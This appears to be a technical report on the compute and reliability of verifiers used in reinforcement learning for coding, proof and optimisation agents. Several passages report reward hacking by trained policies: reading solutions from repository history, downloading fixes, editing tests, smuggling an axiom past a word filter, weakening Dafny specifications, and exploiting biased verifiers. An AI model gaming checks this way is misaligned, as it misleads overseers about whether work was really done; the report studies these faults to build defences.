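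Sandman now tracks each request until its sandbox goes to another user or disappears. If the cluster returns an error, Sandman checks whether the sandbox exists anyway and deletes it. When Yan and colleagues cancelled requests at random times, Sandman left no sandboxes behind, while OpenSandbox left 191 running after 215 cancellations. The team had set the OpenSandbox sandboxes to expire after four hours, but the default of ten minutes would have limited the waste.

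### Why a 110-fold difference shrinks to 1.8

A sandbox's *cold start* is the time from requesting it to being able to run a command in it. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared cold starts for single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers under Kubernetes and cloud virtual machines. For the simplest workload, the hosted sandbox started fastest and the cloud virtual machine slowest, taking up to 110 times as long. All the authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

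They then ran fixed sequences of 150 agent actions, without a language model. Each sequence took 42.5 seconds on the slowest system and 23.4 seconds on the fastest. A million rollouts would take 11,811 hours of sandbox time on the slowest system and 6,495 on the fastest, a ratio of only 1.8.

The ratio shrinks because a sandbox starts once per rollout, while the work that follows takes a similar time on every system. The measurements would fit a fast system that starts in 0.2 seconds and a slow one that starts in 19.3, if both then took 23.2 seconds to run the actions. The start times differ by a factor of about 100, but the totals are 23.4 and 42.5 seconds. In reality, the time per action may also differ.

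Even the figure of 1.8 overstates the difference for real training, because the projection leaves out the time the policy spends generating text. An extra 19 seconds would lengthen the average 2,308-second rollout of Zeng and colleagues' coding agent by less than 1%. The sandbox stays open throughout the rollout, so its running time would grow by a similarly small share. Cold start matters much more when rollouts are short or when a synchronous batch waits for its slowest sandbox.

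### Processor and memory supply

At Amazon's list prices for October 2026, a server with 96 virtual cores and 192 GiB of memory costs $4.75 per hour. A coding sandbox with two virtual cores and 8 GiB therefore costs about 10 cents per hour based on its share of the cores, or 20 cents based on its share of the memory. One B200 GPU costs about $20 per hour.

The Amazon campaigns used between 3.3 and 3.75 sandboxes per GPU, or about seven virtual cores per GPU. Sandboxes in a separate Amazon sample used an average of 10.5% of their reserved processor time. At that rate, the sandboxes for one GPU would keep less than one core busy.

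Memory runs out before processor cores do. At Amazon's ratio, training on 10,000 GPUs would need at least 33,000 sandboxes. About 720 of the servers described above would have enough cores for these, but it would take about 1,570 to have enough memory. DSec holds almost 2,400 sandboxes per server at its peak, so about 14 of DeepSeek's much larger servers could hold the same number if the sandboxes were similar, but many of DeepSeek's may be smaller.

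These estimates cover only part of the demand for server processors. DSec's total includes evaluation and building new tasks as well as training, but neither company's figures include agents in commercial use, which also need machines to run commands on. The number of servers needed for training depends heavily on how many sandboxes a company fits on each one. Companies can also handle short peaks without adding servers. DSec, for example, sends some requests to rented cloud machines when its own are more than 80% full.

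## Running test suites: how many tests, and what flaky ones do

Once a grading sandbox is running, it has to build the project, start the test program and run the tests. The time for one verdict is roughly

set-up + build + number of tests run × average time per test

Running fewer tests shortens only the test run itself, and the other steps can take longer. Set-up took Du and colleagues a median of 36.2 seconds when they built each sandbox from its installation script, and 1.04 seconds when they used an image prepared beforehand. Code in a compiled language must still be rebuilt after the policy changes it. The tests may also need their own packages, which Du and colleagues store in the image instead of downloading them for each grading. Grading then took 3.8 seconds instead of 2.7, but the verdict no longer depended on the network.

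Most test suites finish quickly, but a few take very long. In 3,699 rollouts that Du and colleagues timed, verification took a median of 4.1 seconds but a mean of 35.9, because 1% of the checks took more than 15 minutes. Those checks accounted for at least a quarter of the total time. Finding out why the slowest suites are slow would therefore save more time than removing tests from the typical suite.

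### Stopping at the first failure

If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the verifier can stop at the first failure. How much this saves depends on how wrong the program is. When a program fails m of K tests and the tests run in random order, the first failure comes on average at test number

(K + 1) / (m + 1)

If checking stops at the first failure, a 200-test suite runs about 10 tests on a program that fails 20 of them, about 100 on a program that fails only one, and all 200 on a correct program. If half the rollouts are correct and the other half fail 20 tests each, stopping early roughly halves the number of tests run. But if the build takes 30 seconds and the full suite takes 20, the average check time drops only from 50 seconds to about 40. Stopping early also saves less as the policy improves, because more rollouts pass.

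Stopping early rules out a *pass-rate reward*, the share of tests a program passes. A program that passes 150 of 200 tests would earn 0.75 instead of 0. This looks valuable on hard problems, because GRPO could then learn even from groups in which no rollout passes every test.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards on competition-style problems. They trained three models for 768 steps each, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Each run needed about 786,000 verdicts, so making the test suite one second faster would save about 218 hours of processor time per run.

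The pass-rate reward sped up early learning in the main experiment, but the advantage disappeared. After training with GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 40.9% of test problems on the first attempt with the pass-rate reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Qwen3-4B solved 44.2% with the pass-rate reward and 46.4% with the all-or-nothing reward. When the models had 16 attempts per problem, they solved about two percentage points fewer problems with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons. One of the four used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

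The pass rate did add detail to the reward, since 47.2% of programs in groups with differing rewards scored between 0 and 1. But Li, Liu and colleagues argue that it is a poor measure of how close a program is to correct. A brute-force program may pass most tests and still need a different algorithm, while a program with one wrong character may fail nearly all of them. Rewarding partial success then pushes the policy in conflicting directions. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, nor did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of training. For problems of this kind, stopping at the first failed test seems to lose little. Repository tasks could differ, since a partly working patch there may be closer to a full repair.

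### Running only some of the tests

A smaller suite also saves time on correct programs, but it accepts more wrong ones. Suppose the verifier picks 20 of the 200 tests at random. A program that would fail 20 tests in the full suite still passes about 11% of the time, and one that would fail only two passes 81% of the time. Random selection therefore catches most badly broken programs but usually misses those that fail only on one or two edge cases.

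In a repository task, one or more tests reproduce the reported fault, and the others check that existing features still work. The first group is often much smaller, so developers may choose to run only those tests, but this can let wrong patches through. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent trained with GRPO solved 36.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In about another 25%, its patch passed the test for the reported fault but broke a test that had passed before. A verifier that ran only the fault's own tests would have accepted both sets of patches, and about 41% of the patches it accepted would have been wrong. This estimate relies on an automatic classification of the failures, and it comes from an evaluation. In training, the policy could also learn to produce more of these faulty patches, because they would earn full reward.

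Developers can also select tests by difficulty. Li, Liu and colleagues estimated each test's difficulty from how often models of varying ability passed it. They used these estimates to weight the tests, but a developer could also use them to drop tests that almost every program passes.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses tests by what the task requires. The system removes a feature from an existing project, asks the policy to write it again, and tests the result against the original code's behaviour. Each test records the requirement it covers. An agent then removes checks that the task description doesn't justify, such as the exact wording of an error message, because these would reject correct programs.

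Even carefully written tests need checking against real attempts. Ye and colleagues had a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent check whether the test results were right. They rejected tasks where a wrong program had passed or a correct one had failed. In an ablation, training on 3,000 tasks from the filtered set produced a better policy on all three benchmarks than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones. The filtering also removed tasks with leaked solutions and tasks that were too easy or too hard, so better tests may explain only part of the gain.

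### Why the same code passes and fails

Rewards from running tests can be noisy, because a *flaky test* can both pass and fail on the same unchanged code. Li, Wang and colleagues ran the known correct solution of each candidate task three times, and the outcomes disagreed in 6.8% of tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two collections of repository tasks. These percentages aren't the share of verdicts that are wrong, because a flaky task may give the right verdict most of the time.

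They found several causes:

- **Test order.** A test may rely on a file or setting that an earlier test left behind, and fail when it runs first.
- **Hash seeds.** Python changes how it hashes text each time it starts, so a set of words can come out in a different order. A test that compares the printed set with a fixed line will sometimes fail.
- **Time zones.** A timestamp without a time zone can fall on different dates on different servers.
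- **Network.** A package index or outside service may change or stop responding.
- **Thread timing.** A test may read a result before a background thread has finished writing it. Tests of a program's speed have a similar problem on busy servers.

Among the SWE-Gym tasks they discarded, set order, hash seeds and time zones were the main causes.

### How rare failures add up

Rare random failures in individual tests add up when a patch must pass the whole suite. Suppose a suite has 200 tests, and each fails at random 0.1% of the time. A correct patch passes all of them with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, so the verifier rejects 18% of correct patches. Wrong patches fail anyway, so the random failures cause mostly false negatives.

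These errors are especially wasteful when the policy already solves a task reliably. A group of eight correct rollouts should leave the policy unchanged, but there is an 80% chance that at least one is wrongly marked as a failure. If exactly one is, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, though all eight are equally good. Over many groups these errors cancel out if every correct patch is equally likely to be marked wrong, but each error still makes the update noisier.

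A pass-rate reward doesn't avoid this problem. The unlucky rollout would score 0.995 instead of 0, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor as the gap between that rollout and the others, so the advantages would again be −2.65 and +0.38.

### Removing flakiness before training

Flaky tests are particularly harmful to the method of Li, Wang and colleagues, which returns a sandbox to an earlier point in a rollout, tries a different action there and compares the final verdicts. A random test failure would look like an effect of the action. They therefore ran each known solution in three separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and kept a task only if the outcomes were identical. This removed 166 SWE-Gym tasks and left 3,472 tasks (2,272 from SWE-Gym and 1,200 from SWE-rebench).

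They also held package versions and web responses constant. Installation commands go to a mirror that serves the exact package versions that were available when the task joined the training set. For the few tasks whose tests use the web, the system records the responses during a run of the known solution and replays them later. If a request doesn't match a recorded one, the system reports an error in the task and excludes it, so the policy isn't penalized.

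Three runs are enough to find tests that fail often, but they miss many rare failures. The suite in the example above, which rejects 18% of correct patches, would pass three times in a row with probability 0.55. Ye and colleagues require four passes with the original code and two failures without it, but the same suite would pass all four times with probability 0.45. Shuffling the test order and changing the seeds makes flaky tests more likely to fail during filtering if order or seeds are the cause. This kind of filter also runs the tests only on the known solution, so it may miss timing problems that appear when the policy's patches run different code.

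### Rerunning failed tests

A verifier can also handle random failures during training by rerunning only the tests that failed. In the example, a test would then have to fail twice in a row for the verifier to reject a correct patch. That happens once in a million attempts, so the share of correct patches rejected falls from 18% to 0.02%. The reruns add an average of 0.2 tests per correct patch. A verifier that stops at the first failure has to rerun that test and, if it passes, continue with the rest of the suite.

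This works only if the second run is independent of the first. A test that failed because of the server's time zone will fail again on the same server, and one that failed because the processor was busy may too. Rerunning in a new sandbox is safer but adds set-up time.

Reruns also make patches that work only intermittently more likely to pass. Suppose a patch introduces a timing fault that makes one test fail half the time. The patch passes 50% of the time without reruns, 75% with one and 87.5% with two. Reruns would therefore increase the policy's reward for unreliable code, and GRPO would penalize the fault less often.

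Requiring a failed test to pass two reruns in a row reduces this bias. The intermittent patch then passes 62.5% of the time instead of 75%, and the verifier still rejects only 0.04% of correct patches. Another option is to rerun only tests that have also failed on the known solution, so that a rerun can't hide a new timing fault in a stable test. But a test that fails 0.1% of the time needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure, which is rarely practical for thousands of tasks.

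### When the sandbox fails instead of the policy

Some rollouts get no meaningful verdict because a sandbox crashed or a package was missing. The training system can score such a rollout zero, retry it or drop it. The table shows the advantages in a group of eight rollouts, four of them correct, when an infrastructure failure hits one of the correct ones.

| Treatment | Affected rollout | Other correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
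|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Retry successfully | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Drop | None | +1.15 | −0.87 |

Scoring zero is simplest, but it penalizes correct work. Retrying gives the right result, and it takes little extra work if only the final check failed, because the system can apply the saved patch in a new sandbox. If the agent's own sandbox crashed, the system may have to rerun the whole rollout, which takes about 15 minutes on average in Du and colleagues' runs.

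Du and colleagues drop these rollouts from the group's advantage calculation and from the update. They excluded 2.4% of rollouts with OpenHands SDK, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code, three programs that connect the policy to its tools. If failures were independent, a rate of 7.1% would remove at least one rollout from 45% of groups of eight. Rollouts that reach a limit on turns or tokens keep their verdicts, because the policy is responsible for reaching the limit.

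Infrastructure failures can be hard to tell apart from failures the policy caused. Most of the rollouts excluded with Claude Code had run out of time, which can happen because the server is slow or because the policy started a slow command. A sandbox can also crash because the policy's code used too much memory. If the system drops all such rollouts, the policy never learns to avoid causing timeouts and crashes. A package may be missing because the image lacks it or because the policy removed it, and running the known solution in a fresh copy of the same image can help to tell which. Du and colleagues also make set-up stop at the first error, so that an incomplete build counts as an infrastructure failure instead of a failed patch.

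Lost rollouts can also distort evaluations. In an experiment comparing four sets of training tasks, Du and colleagues' system scored lost validation rollouts as zero. Excluding them changed the results by 0.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The same untrained model's scores varied by 2.4 points across the four runs before this correction and by 0.8 points after it.

### Errors that the policy can learn

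Crashes and flaky tests mostly affect rollouts at random. Du and colleagues also found faults that consistently reward the wrong behaviour or make the verdict independent of what the policy did. The rates below are from before they added the defences.

| Fault | Rate | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the solution in the project's history | 4.6 to 20.5% | Hide the history until grading |
| Agent downloads the published fix | 1.9% | Firewall that the agent cannot change |
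| Agent edits the tests | 2.4 to 19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo edits to test files |
| Grader applies the known solution itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
| Grader needs the network | Not measured | Store its packages in the image |
| Project build is incomplete | Not measured | Stop and report a set-up failure |

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies why this difference matters. It defines *random noise* as errors that depend on nothing about the policy's output except whether it is correct. *Systematic errors* also depend on other features of the output, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them, and the error rate changes during training.

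To measure the effect of wrong verdicts, the experiment added errors to the output of an exact verifier. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 256 rollouts per step, four per problem. Each model learned from the faulty verdicts, while the exact verdicts measured its real performance.

Random noise mainly slowed learning. At moderate noise levels, the policy eventually reached about the same performance as with exact verdicts. This agrees with earlier theoretical work by Rad and colleagues, which predicts that training can succeed as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The 200-test suite above easily meets this condition, since it accepts 82% of correct patches and hardly any wrong ones. Its random failures would probably waste compute without limiting what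 the policy can learn.

Systematic false negatives also delayed learning without preventing it, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Such workarounds are possible only if the verifier accepts some correct answers. A test that rejects every correct patch for a task gives no learning signal on that task, however long training continues.

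Systematic false positives did more damage, and the outcome depended on which wrong answers the verifier accepted. When it accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and the policy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly correct reasoning and again levelled off below its potential. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero because the policy learned to write Python-like code and invent the code's output instead of doing the calculation.

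Egashira and colleagues explain this by comparing outputs that trigger the error with the rest of their group. If the triggering outputs are correct more often than the others, rewarding them still favours useful behaviour, and training tends to level off. If they are wrong more often and already common, training tends to collapse. The initial error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome. A verifier that accepted close answers on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policy ended up worse.

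The experiments used small models on an arithmetic task with artificial errors, so the results may not carry over directly to code. They suggest that a missing test is more dangerous than a flaky one. A program that passes a reduced suite is still more likely to be correct than one that fails it, so the performance of a policy trained on that suite would probably level off instead of collapsing. Editing the tests could be worse, because a policy can then earn reward without fixing the program.

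In the same experiments, using the exact verifier once every ten steps largely restored learning in the cases that had levelled off, though the "python" case needed it every second step. A developer could try the same with test suites by running 20 of 200 tests in most steps and all 200 in every tenth, which would average 38 tests per program, or 19% of the suite. For code, however, even the full suite only approximates an exact verifier.

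## Checking proofs with Lean and with solver-based verifiers

Proof checkers give flaky verdicts less often than test suites, because a proof doesn't depend on the network, the date or the order of other tests. When *AXLE* compared three ways of running Lean on 5,000 proofs, all three gave the same verdict on every proof. Most of the time and compute in proof checking goes to loading a very large library, to a few slow proof steps and, in some training systems, to finding the proof first.

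### The stages of a Lean check

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The policy writes a file that imports Mathlib (Lean's mathematics library), states the theorem and gives a proof. A full check has five stages:

1. Lean loads Mathlib, which contains more than 250,000 theorems.
2. Lean *elaborates* the statement, which means that it fills in everything the short text leaves out, such as whether the numbers are whole or real.
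3. Lean runs the proof's *tactics*, small programs that each construct part of the proof. One tactic might replace "a is even" with "a = r + r for some r", and another might do the algebra.
4. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. An error in a tactic therefore can't normally make a wrong proof pass.
5. A final check confirms that the file proves the theorem in the task, without placeholders or extra axioms.

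Loading the library takes about four seconds each time. The kernel is usually fast because it checks a finished proof instead of searching for one, though proofs that rely on long calculations can slow it down.

The time spent running tactics varies most. The simplification tactic applies rewriting rules until none fits, so two rules that undo each other can keep it running forever. Another tactic proves inequalities by multiplying pairs of known facts and looking for a useful combination. Ten facts give 55 products, counting squares, and 40 give 820. Lean limits the work on each theorem by default, but a proof can remove this limit with one line, so a training system needs its own timeout.

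### Loading the library once

A server can avoid most of the loading time by keeping Mathlib in memory. Kimina Lean Server does this with a pool of Lean processes that stay running and check one proof after another. AXLE also keeps Mathlib loaded, but runs each proof in a separate process. The table compares the two with starting Lean afresh for every proof. All three setups checked eight proofs at a time on an eight-core machine.

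| System | Median time | 90th percentile | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 |
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 |
| New Lean process for each proof | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 |

Starting afresh for each proof adds about four seconds to both the median and the 90th-percentile check time, which is consistent with a fixed loading time. Keeping the library loaded makes the median check five times as fast but only doubles the number of proofs checked per second, because slow proofs take up much of the total time. Eight workers finishing 2.09 proofs per second spend an average of 3.8 seconds on each, almost four times the median.

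Adding workers increases throughput only while there are free cores. On eight cores, AXLE's throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of proofs checked at once, up to eight. With 16 at once, throughput stayed at 2.09 proofs per second, while the median time per proof rose to 4.68 seconds.

In the Lean run by Milikic and colleagues, 64 workers took seven minutes to check 1,024 proofs. At an average of 3.8 seconds per proof, 64 workers with a core each would need only one to two minutes. The proofs in that run may have been harder, but competition for cores also looks like a plausible cause of the delay, because adding workers barely raised throughput, just as in AXLE's test with too few cores. At AXLE's rate, the 640 cores that Kimina-Prover Preview used could check about 167 proofs per second, or 1,024 proofs in about six seconds plus the time for any slow ones still running.

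AXLE runs each check in a separate process, so a proof can't change settings or definitions that affect later ones, and a crash stops only one check. The processes also can't access the network or write to files. This isolation adds 0.3 seconds to the median check compared with Kimina Lean Server but reduces throughput by only 2%. In training, this slowdown seems worth accepting to avoid verdicts that depend on what the worker checked before.

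### Checking that the proof proves the right theorem

A file can compile without proving what the task asked for. One of AXLE's examples redefines the square root of a number as the number itself and then "proves" that the square root of 4 is 4. Searching the text for forbidden words doesn't catch every such trick. In the FormalQualBench benchmark, a coding agent assembled the word "axiom" from two pieces, so that the word never appeared in the file, and used the resulting axiom to reach the goal.

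AXLE's strict check examines Lean's compiled output instead of the source text. It rejects placeholders, reworded theorems, code marked as unsafe, and any axiom outside a list of three standard ones. This adds little work beyond compilation because Lean has already worked out the exact form of the theorem, so the check only has to compare that form with the task and look up which axioms the proof uses.

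Two other strict checkers, SafeVerify and Comparator, do much more work because they reload the library for each proof and run the file's declarations through the kernel again. On 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, the median check took 0.97 seconds with AXLE, 10.1 with SafeVerify and 95.7 with Comparator. The differences in throughput were smaller because all three had slow cases. AXLE checked four times as many proofs per second as SafeVerify and about 17 times as many as Comparator.

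Lean files can contain programs that add a statement to Lean's records without a kernel check. AXLE would accept a "proof" that relies on such a statement, but a checker that does the extra work of rerunning the kernel would reject it.

No request in the comparison exploited this gap. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that AXLE accepted, but only because it compared internal names that differed between files. However, AXLE accepted only about 58 of the 1,000 requests, and finding no false positives among so few still allows for a rate of up to about 5%. The requests also came from ordinary users, not from a policy trained to earn reward. *AXLE* recommends adding a stricter checker when the proofs may be adversarial.

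### How Dafny and Nagini check programs

Dafny and Nagini check programs against a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the policy receives the specification and writes both the program and *annotations*, facts that help the verifier prove that the program meets the specification.

One example is a program that looks for the value x in an array and returns its position. The specification requires that x is at that position and nowhere before it, or that the program returns the array's length if x is absent. The program looks at one element at a time, and an annotation on the loop states that x does not occur among the elements already passed. Dafny turns this into logical conditions, called *proof obligations*:

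- The annotation is true before the loop starts.
- If it is true before one pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards.
- If it is true when the loop ends, the result meets the specification.
- The program never reads outside the array, and the loop eventually stops.

An automatic solver then tries to prove each condition. The policy therefore writes a few annotations instead of a full proof, and the solver does more of the search on a CPU.

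The solver's running time is hard to predict. A condition about every element of an array covers an unlimited number of cases, and the solver has to choose which ones to use. Depending on that choice, the proof may finish in milliseconds or the solver may keep generating further cases without end. Renaming a variable or reordering two facts can change which cases the solver tries first, so an edit that doesn't change what the program does can turn a quick check into a timeout. Ma and colleagues count a timeout as a failed verification, although it doesn't show that the program is wrong.

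The team allows 30 seconds per check for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, because Nagini must translate the Python program into the language of Viper, another verification system, before its solver starts. Viper runs on a Java virtual machine, which is slow to start. The team keeps Nagini processes running between checks, much as Lean servers keep Mathlib loaded, and this cuts the time per check to roughly a tenth. Nagini still takes about three times as long as Dafny.

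One rollout can require many checks. In held-out tests on Dafny tasks that require writing a program, the largest policy submitted about two versions per rollout. The system scores each version twice, once as written and once with annotations from a second model trained to write them. The largest policy trained on 128 to 256 rollouts per step. At two submissions per rollout, a step with 256 rollouts could need about 1,000 checks, not counting checks the policy requests while working.

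### Using failed proofs

Ma and colleagues use the verifier's list of unproved obligations to give partial credit. The reward is a weighted share of the obligations the solver proves, plus a bonus if it proves them all. The number of obligations is fixed beforehand, so the policy can't raise its score by adding easy ones.

Partial credit made a large difference when the policy had to write both the program and the annotations. A 35-billion-parameter policy initially solved 66.1% of held-out Dafny tasks. Training raised this to 71.0% with a pass-or-fail reward and to 93.5% with partial credit. When the policy only had to add annotations to a correct program, it reached 75.2% with the pass-or-fail reward and 76.7% with partial credit. These figures come from the best checkpoint on the held-out tasks, so they may all be slightly too high, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 71.0%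 and 93.5%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every rollout fails, because the policy can learn from those groups only with partial credit. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, rewarding the share of passed tests brought no lasting benefit. Proved obligations may measure progress better than passed tests, because each proved obligation covers all possible inputs.

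The policy can also cheat in much the same ways as with Lean, by weakening the specification or adding a line that makes Dafny assume a fact without proof. The system checks every submission for both and penalizes any that do either. At the start of training on the Dafny tasks, 10% to 45% of submissions failed this check, depending on the model. For the largest policy, the share fell to nearly zero.

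The search for forbidden assumptions uses a list of known constructions, so it could miss a new one. In one rollout, after the system had penalized an unproved assumption, the policy's next turn included text about whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

### When the system has to find the proof

In the step-by-step search of *Aristotle*, Lean returns the goals that remain after each attempt, and the search continues from the most promising position.

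This kind of search works best if Lean's state after each step remains available. AXLE keeps no state between requests, so it would have to rerun the proof from the beginning each time. For a 20-step proof, that means running 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps instead of 20, even if every attempt succeeds. Aristotle saves further work by treating positions as identical if they have the same goals and assumptions. It also tries to disprove goals so it can abandon false ones early.

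In another approach, a separate language model writes the proofs. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained policies on mathematics problems without using the known answers. For each problem, the policy writes eight solutions in ordinary language, and the system takes the most common answer. Verification then uses three other models with about 32 billion parameters each:

1. The first translates the problem and the answer into Lean, with up to eight attempts.
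2. The second checks whether a translation has the same meaning as the original.
3. The third tries to prove the translated statement, with up to 16 attempts.

If Lean accepts a proof of an answer, every rollout with that answer earns a reward of 1. If the system finds no proof, rollouts with the most common answer get a small penalty, and the reward for each other rollout depends on how many rollouts share its answer.

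Most of the cost probably comes from generating these models' text rather than from running Lean. In a test on 500 problems, the prover wrote an average of 5,858 tokens per attempt, so 16 failed attempts would total about 94,000 tokens. The policy's eight solutions total at most 24,576 tokens, and the policy in the timing test had only 7 billion parameters.

A training step without verification took about 100 seconds in that timing test. Verification added about 200 seconds when the system had not seen any of the 128 answers before. Judging the answers with a 72-billion-parameter model added only 80 seconds. The proof search would take longer if it didn't stop at the first success.

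The extra time falls during training because the system stores every verdict. When the policy repeats an answer to a problem, the system can look up the result almost instantly. Chen, Fu and colleagues report that the step time approaches 100 seconds as the policy's answers become more consistent.

This saving can begin only on the second pass through the problems. The policy goes through the 7,500 training problems six times in about 352 steps, so the first 59 steps contain only new problems. At 100 seconds per step, the run would take 9.8 hours without verification. Verifying every answer afresh would add about 20 hours, but only about 3.3 if the system could look up every answer after the first pass.

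In the 500-problem test, raising the number of proof attempts from 16 to 64 doubled verification time but increased the share of correct answers proved only from 87.6% to 91.1%. Rollouts lose reward when their answers are correct but the system fails to prove them.

An accepted proof doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because the translation into Lean may have changed the problem. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed Lean verification were correct, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by the model used as a judge. But the judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, compared with 88.0% for the Lean system.

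Despite these errors, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.9% across nine benchmarks, the same as a policy trained with the known answers. Rewarding the most common answer without any proof gave 41.4%. When the answers are known, comparing final answers works equally well and takes almost no compute, so the proof search is useful mainly for problems without known answers.

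## Simulators, timed programs and other slow measurements

A proof checker returns pass or fail, but for many tasks the verifier must measure something, such as how far a machine throws a boulder, how long a program runs or how well a trained model predicts. These measurements are often slow, and they contain errors. GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt, so an error does harm when it is as large as the real differences between those rollouts.

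### A physics simulator

Zhang and colleagues' *Besiege* testbed simulates only machines whose parts attach properly and don't badly overlap, which saves time early in training, when many designs fail these checks. For each valid machine, the system translates the policy's program into the game's file format, runs the physics in a scripted scene and computes the score from the recorded positions, speeds, flight paths and broken parts.

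Zhang and colleagues switch on the powered parts of every machine on the same fixed schedule, so that differences in controls don't affect the scores. The fixed schedule also saves simulations, because finding the best controls for each machine would mean running it many times.

The time for one verdict is the number of time steps multiplied by the time each step takes to compute. A simulator that advances 0.02 seconds at a time needs 500 steps to cover a ten-second throw. At two milliseconds of processor time per step, the simulation takes one second, and 512 rollouts take about eight and a half minutes on one core. If the game can only run at its normal speed, each throw takes ten seconds.

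### What makes a simulation slow

Longer time steps would make a simulation cheaper, but they can make it unstable. If a simulated spring moves too far in one step, it overshoots, then overshoots further in the other direction, until the machine flies apart. For common methods, the longest safe step is proportional to

√(mass / stiffness)

so a spring 100 times as stiff needs ten times as many steps.

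Simulations of airflow, heat or stress divide space into cells. Halving the cell width in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. Many methods also require halving the time step, so the computation increases 16-fold. A coarser grid takes less computation but may rank designs differently than a finer one would.

Some systems also behave differently each time, for example because of wind or uneven ground, so the verifier has to average several runs. If single runs vary by σ around the true mean, the typical error of an average over n independent runs is

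σ / √n

With a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging four runs gives a standard error of 10 points, 16 runs give 5 and 64 runs give 2.5. Halving the error requires four times as many simulations.

### Which simulations a GPU can batch

Each time step in a simulation depends on the one before, so extra processors do little to speed up a small simulation. A GPU can instead run thousands of simulations at once, and it does this efficiently when they all need the same operations on different numbers. Robot training suits this approach because thousands of copies of one robot differ only in their positions and speeds.

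Machines designed by a policy are harder to batch because each has its own parts, joints and points of contact. Every step of the batch would take as long as the most complicated machine requires. Game engines are also usually built to run one scene for one player, so batching may require a new simulator.

Batching doesn't work when the reward is a program's running time, because programs that share a processor slow each other down.

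### Hardware designs and GPU kernels

A chip design goes through several stages, each slower than the last. A simulator first runs the circuit description on test inputs, one clock cycle at a time. A synthesis tool then converts the description into logic gates and estimates the circuit's size and speed. More accurate estimates require a physical layout, which can take hours for a large design.

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply matrices. The verifier compiles it, compares its output with a reference and then times it. The first runs are often slower than later ones, so a well-designed verifier discards them. Running a one-millisecond kernel 100 times takes a tenth of a second, which is usually less than the compile time. But the timing requires a GPU that nothing else is using, and the policy also needs GPUs.

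Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs in six languages, including CUDA, which is used for Nvidia GPUs. Each of the 1,413 training tasks comes with a slow baseline program and a faster one by an expert. A correct program's main score is

(baseline time − program's time) / (baseline time − expert's time)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's program 2 and the policy's program 4, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. The program also gets a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline, and would get another 0.10 for matching the expert. A correct program always earns at least 0.15. A wrong one earns between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether it compiles and runs, so GRPO can learn even from groups in which every program fails.

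The formula makes short and long tasks comparable, but it magnifies timing errors when the expert's program is only slightly faster than the baseline. If the baseline takes 1 second and the expert's program takes 0.9 seconds, a 0.05-second timing error changes the score by 0.5. If the expert's program takes 0.2 seconds, the same error changes the score by only 0.06.

Jing and colleagues time each program once during training, but use the median of three runs for evaluation. With eight rollouts per task and five passes through the tasks, training needs up to 56,520 timings. Timing each program three times would raise this to about 170,000.

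Training raised the share of test tasks with a correct program from 11.1% to 54.6%. It also raised the average speed score, which counts failed programs as zero, from 8.1% to 38.6%. Among correct programs alone, the average works out to about 73% before training and 71% after, so the overall score rose because the policy solved more tasks. The policy may still have learned to write faster code, since the newly solved tasks could be harder to speed up, but these averages don't show it.

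### When each verdict trains a model

In machine-learning engineering tasks, the policy writes a script that loads and prepares data, trains a model and makes predictions. The verifier runs the script and scores the predictions on held-out data. *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 22 such tasks, with a reward that also accounts for running time.

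Scripts that train a model can finish in seconds. In a task to identify the author of a text, one script trained 1,200 decision trees in 13 seconds, and another trained a simpler model in 5 seconds. The simpler model also had a lower error, 0.469 compared with 0.727.

Another of their tasks takes much more compute to verify. The policy proposes changes to a program that trains a small language model on eight GPUs, and the goal is to reach a set prediction error as fast as possible. If each run took five minutes, checking one proposal would take 40 GPU-minutes. A training step with 512 rollouts would then need about 341 GPU-hours for verification alone.

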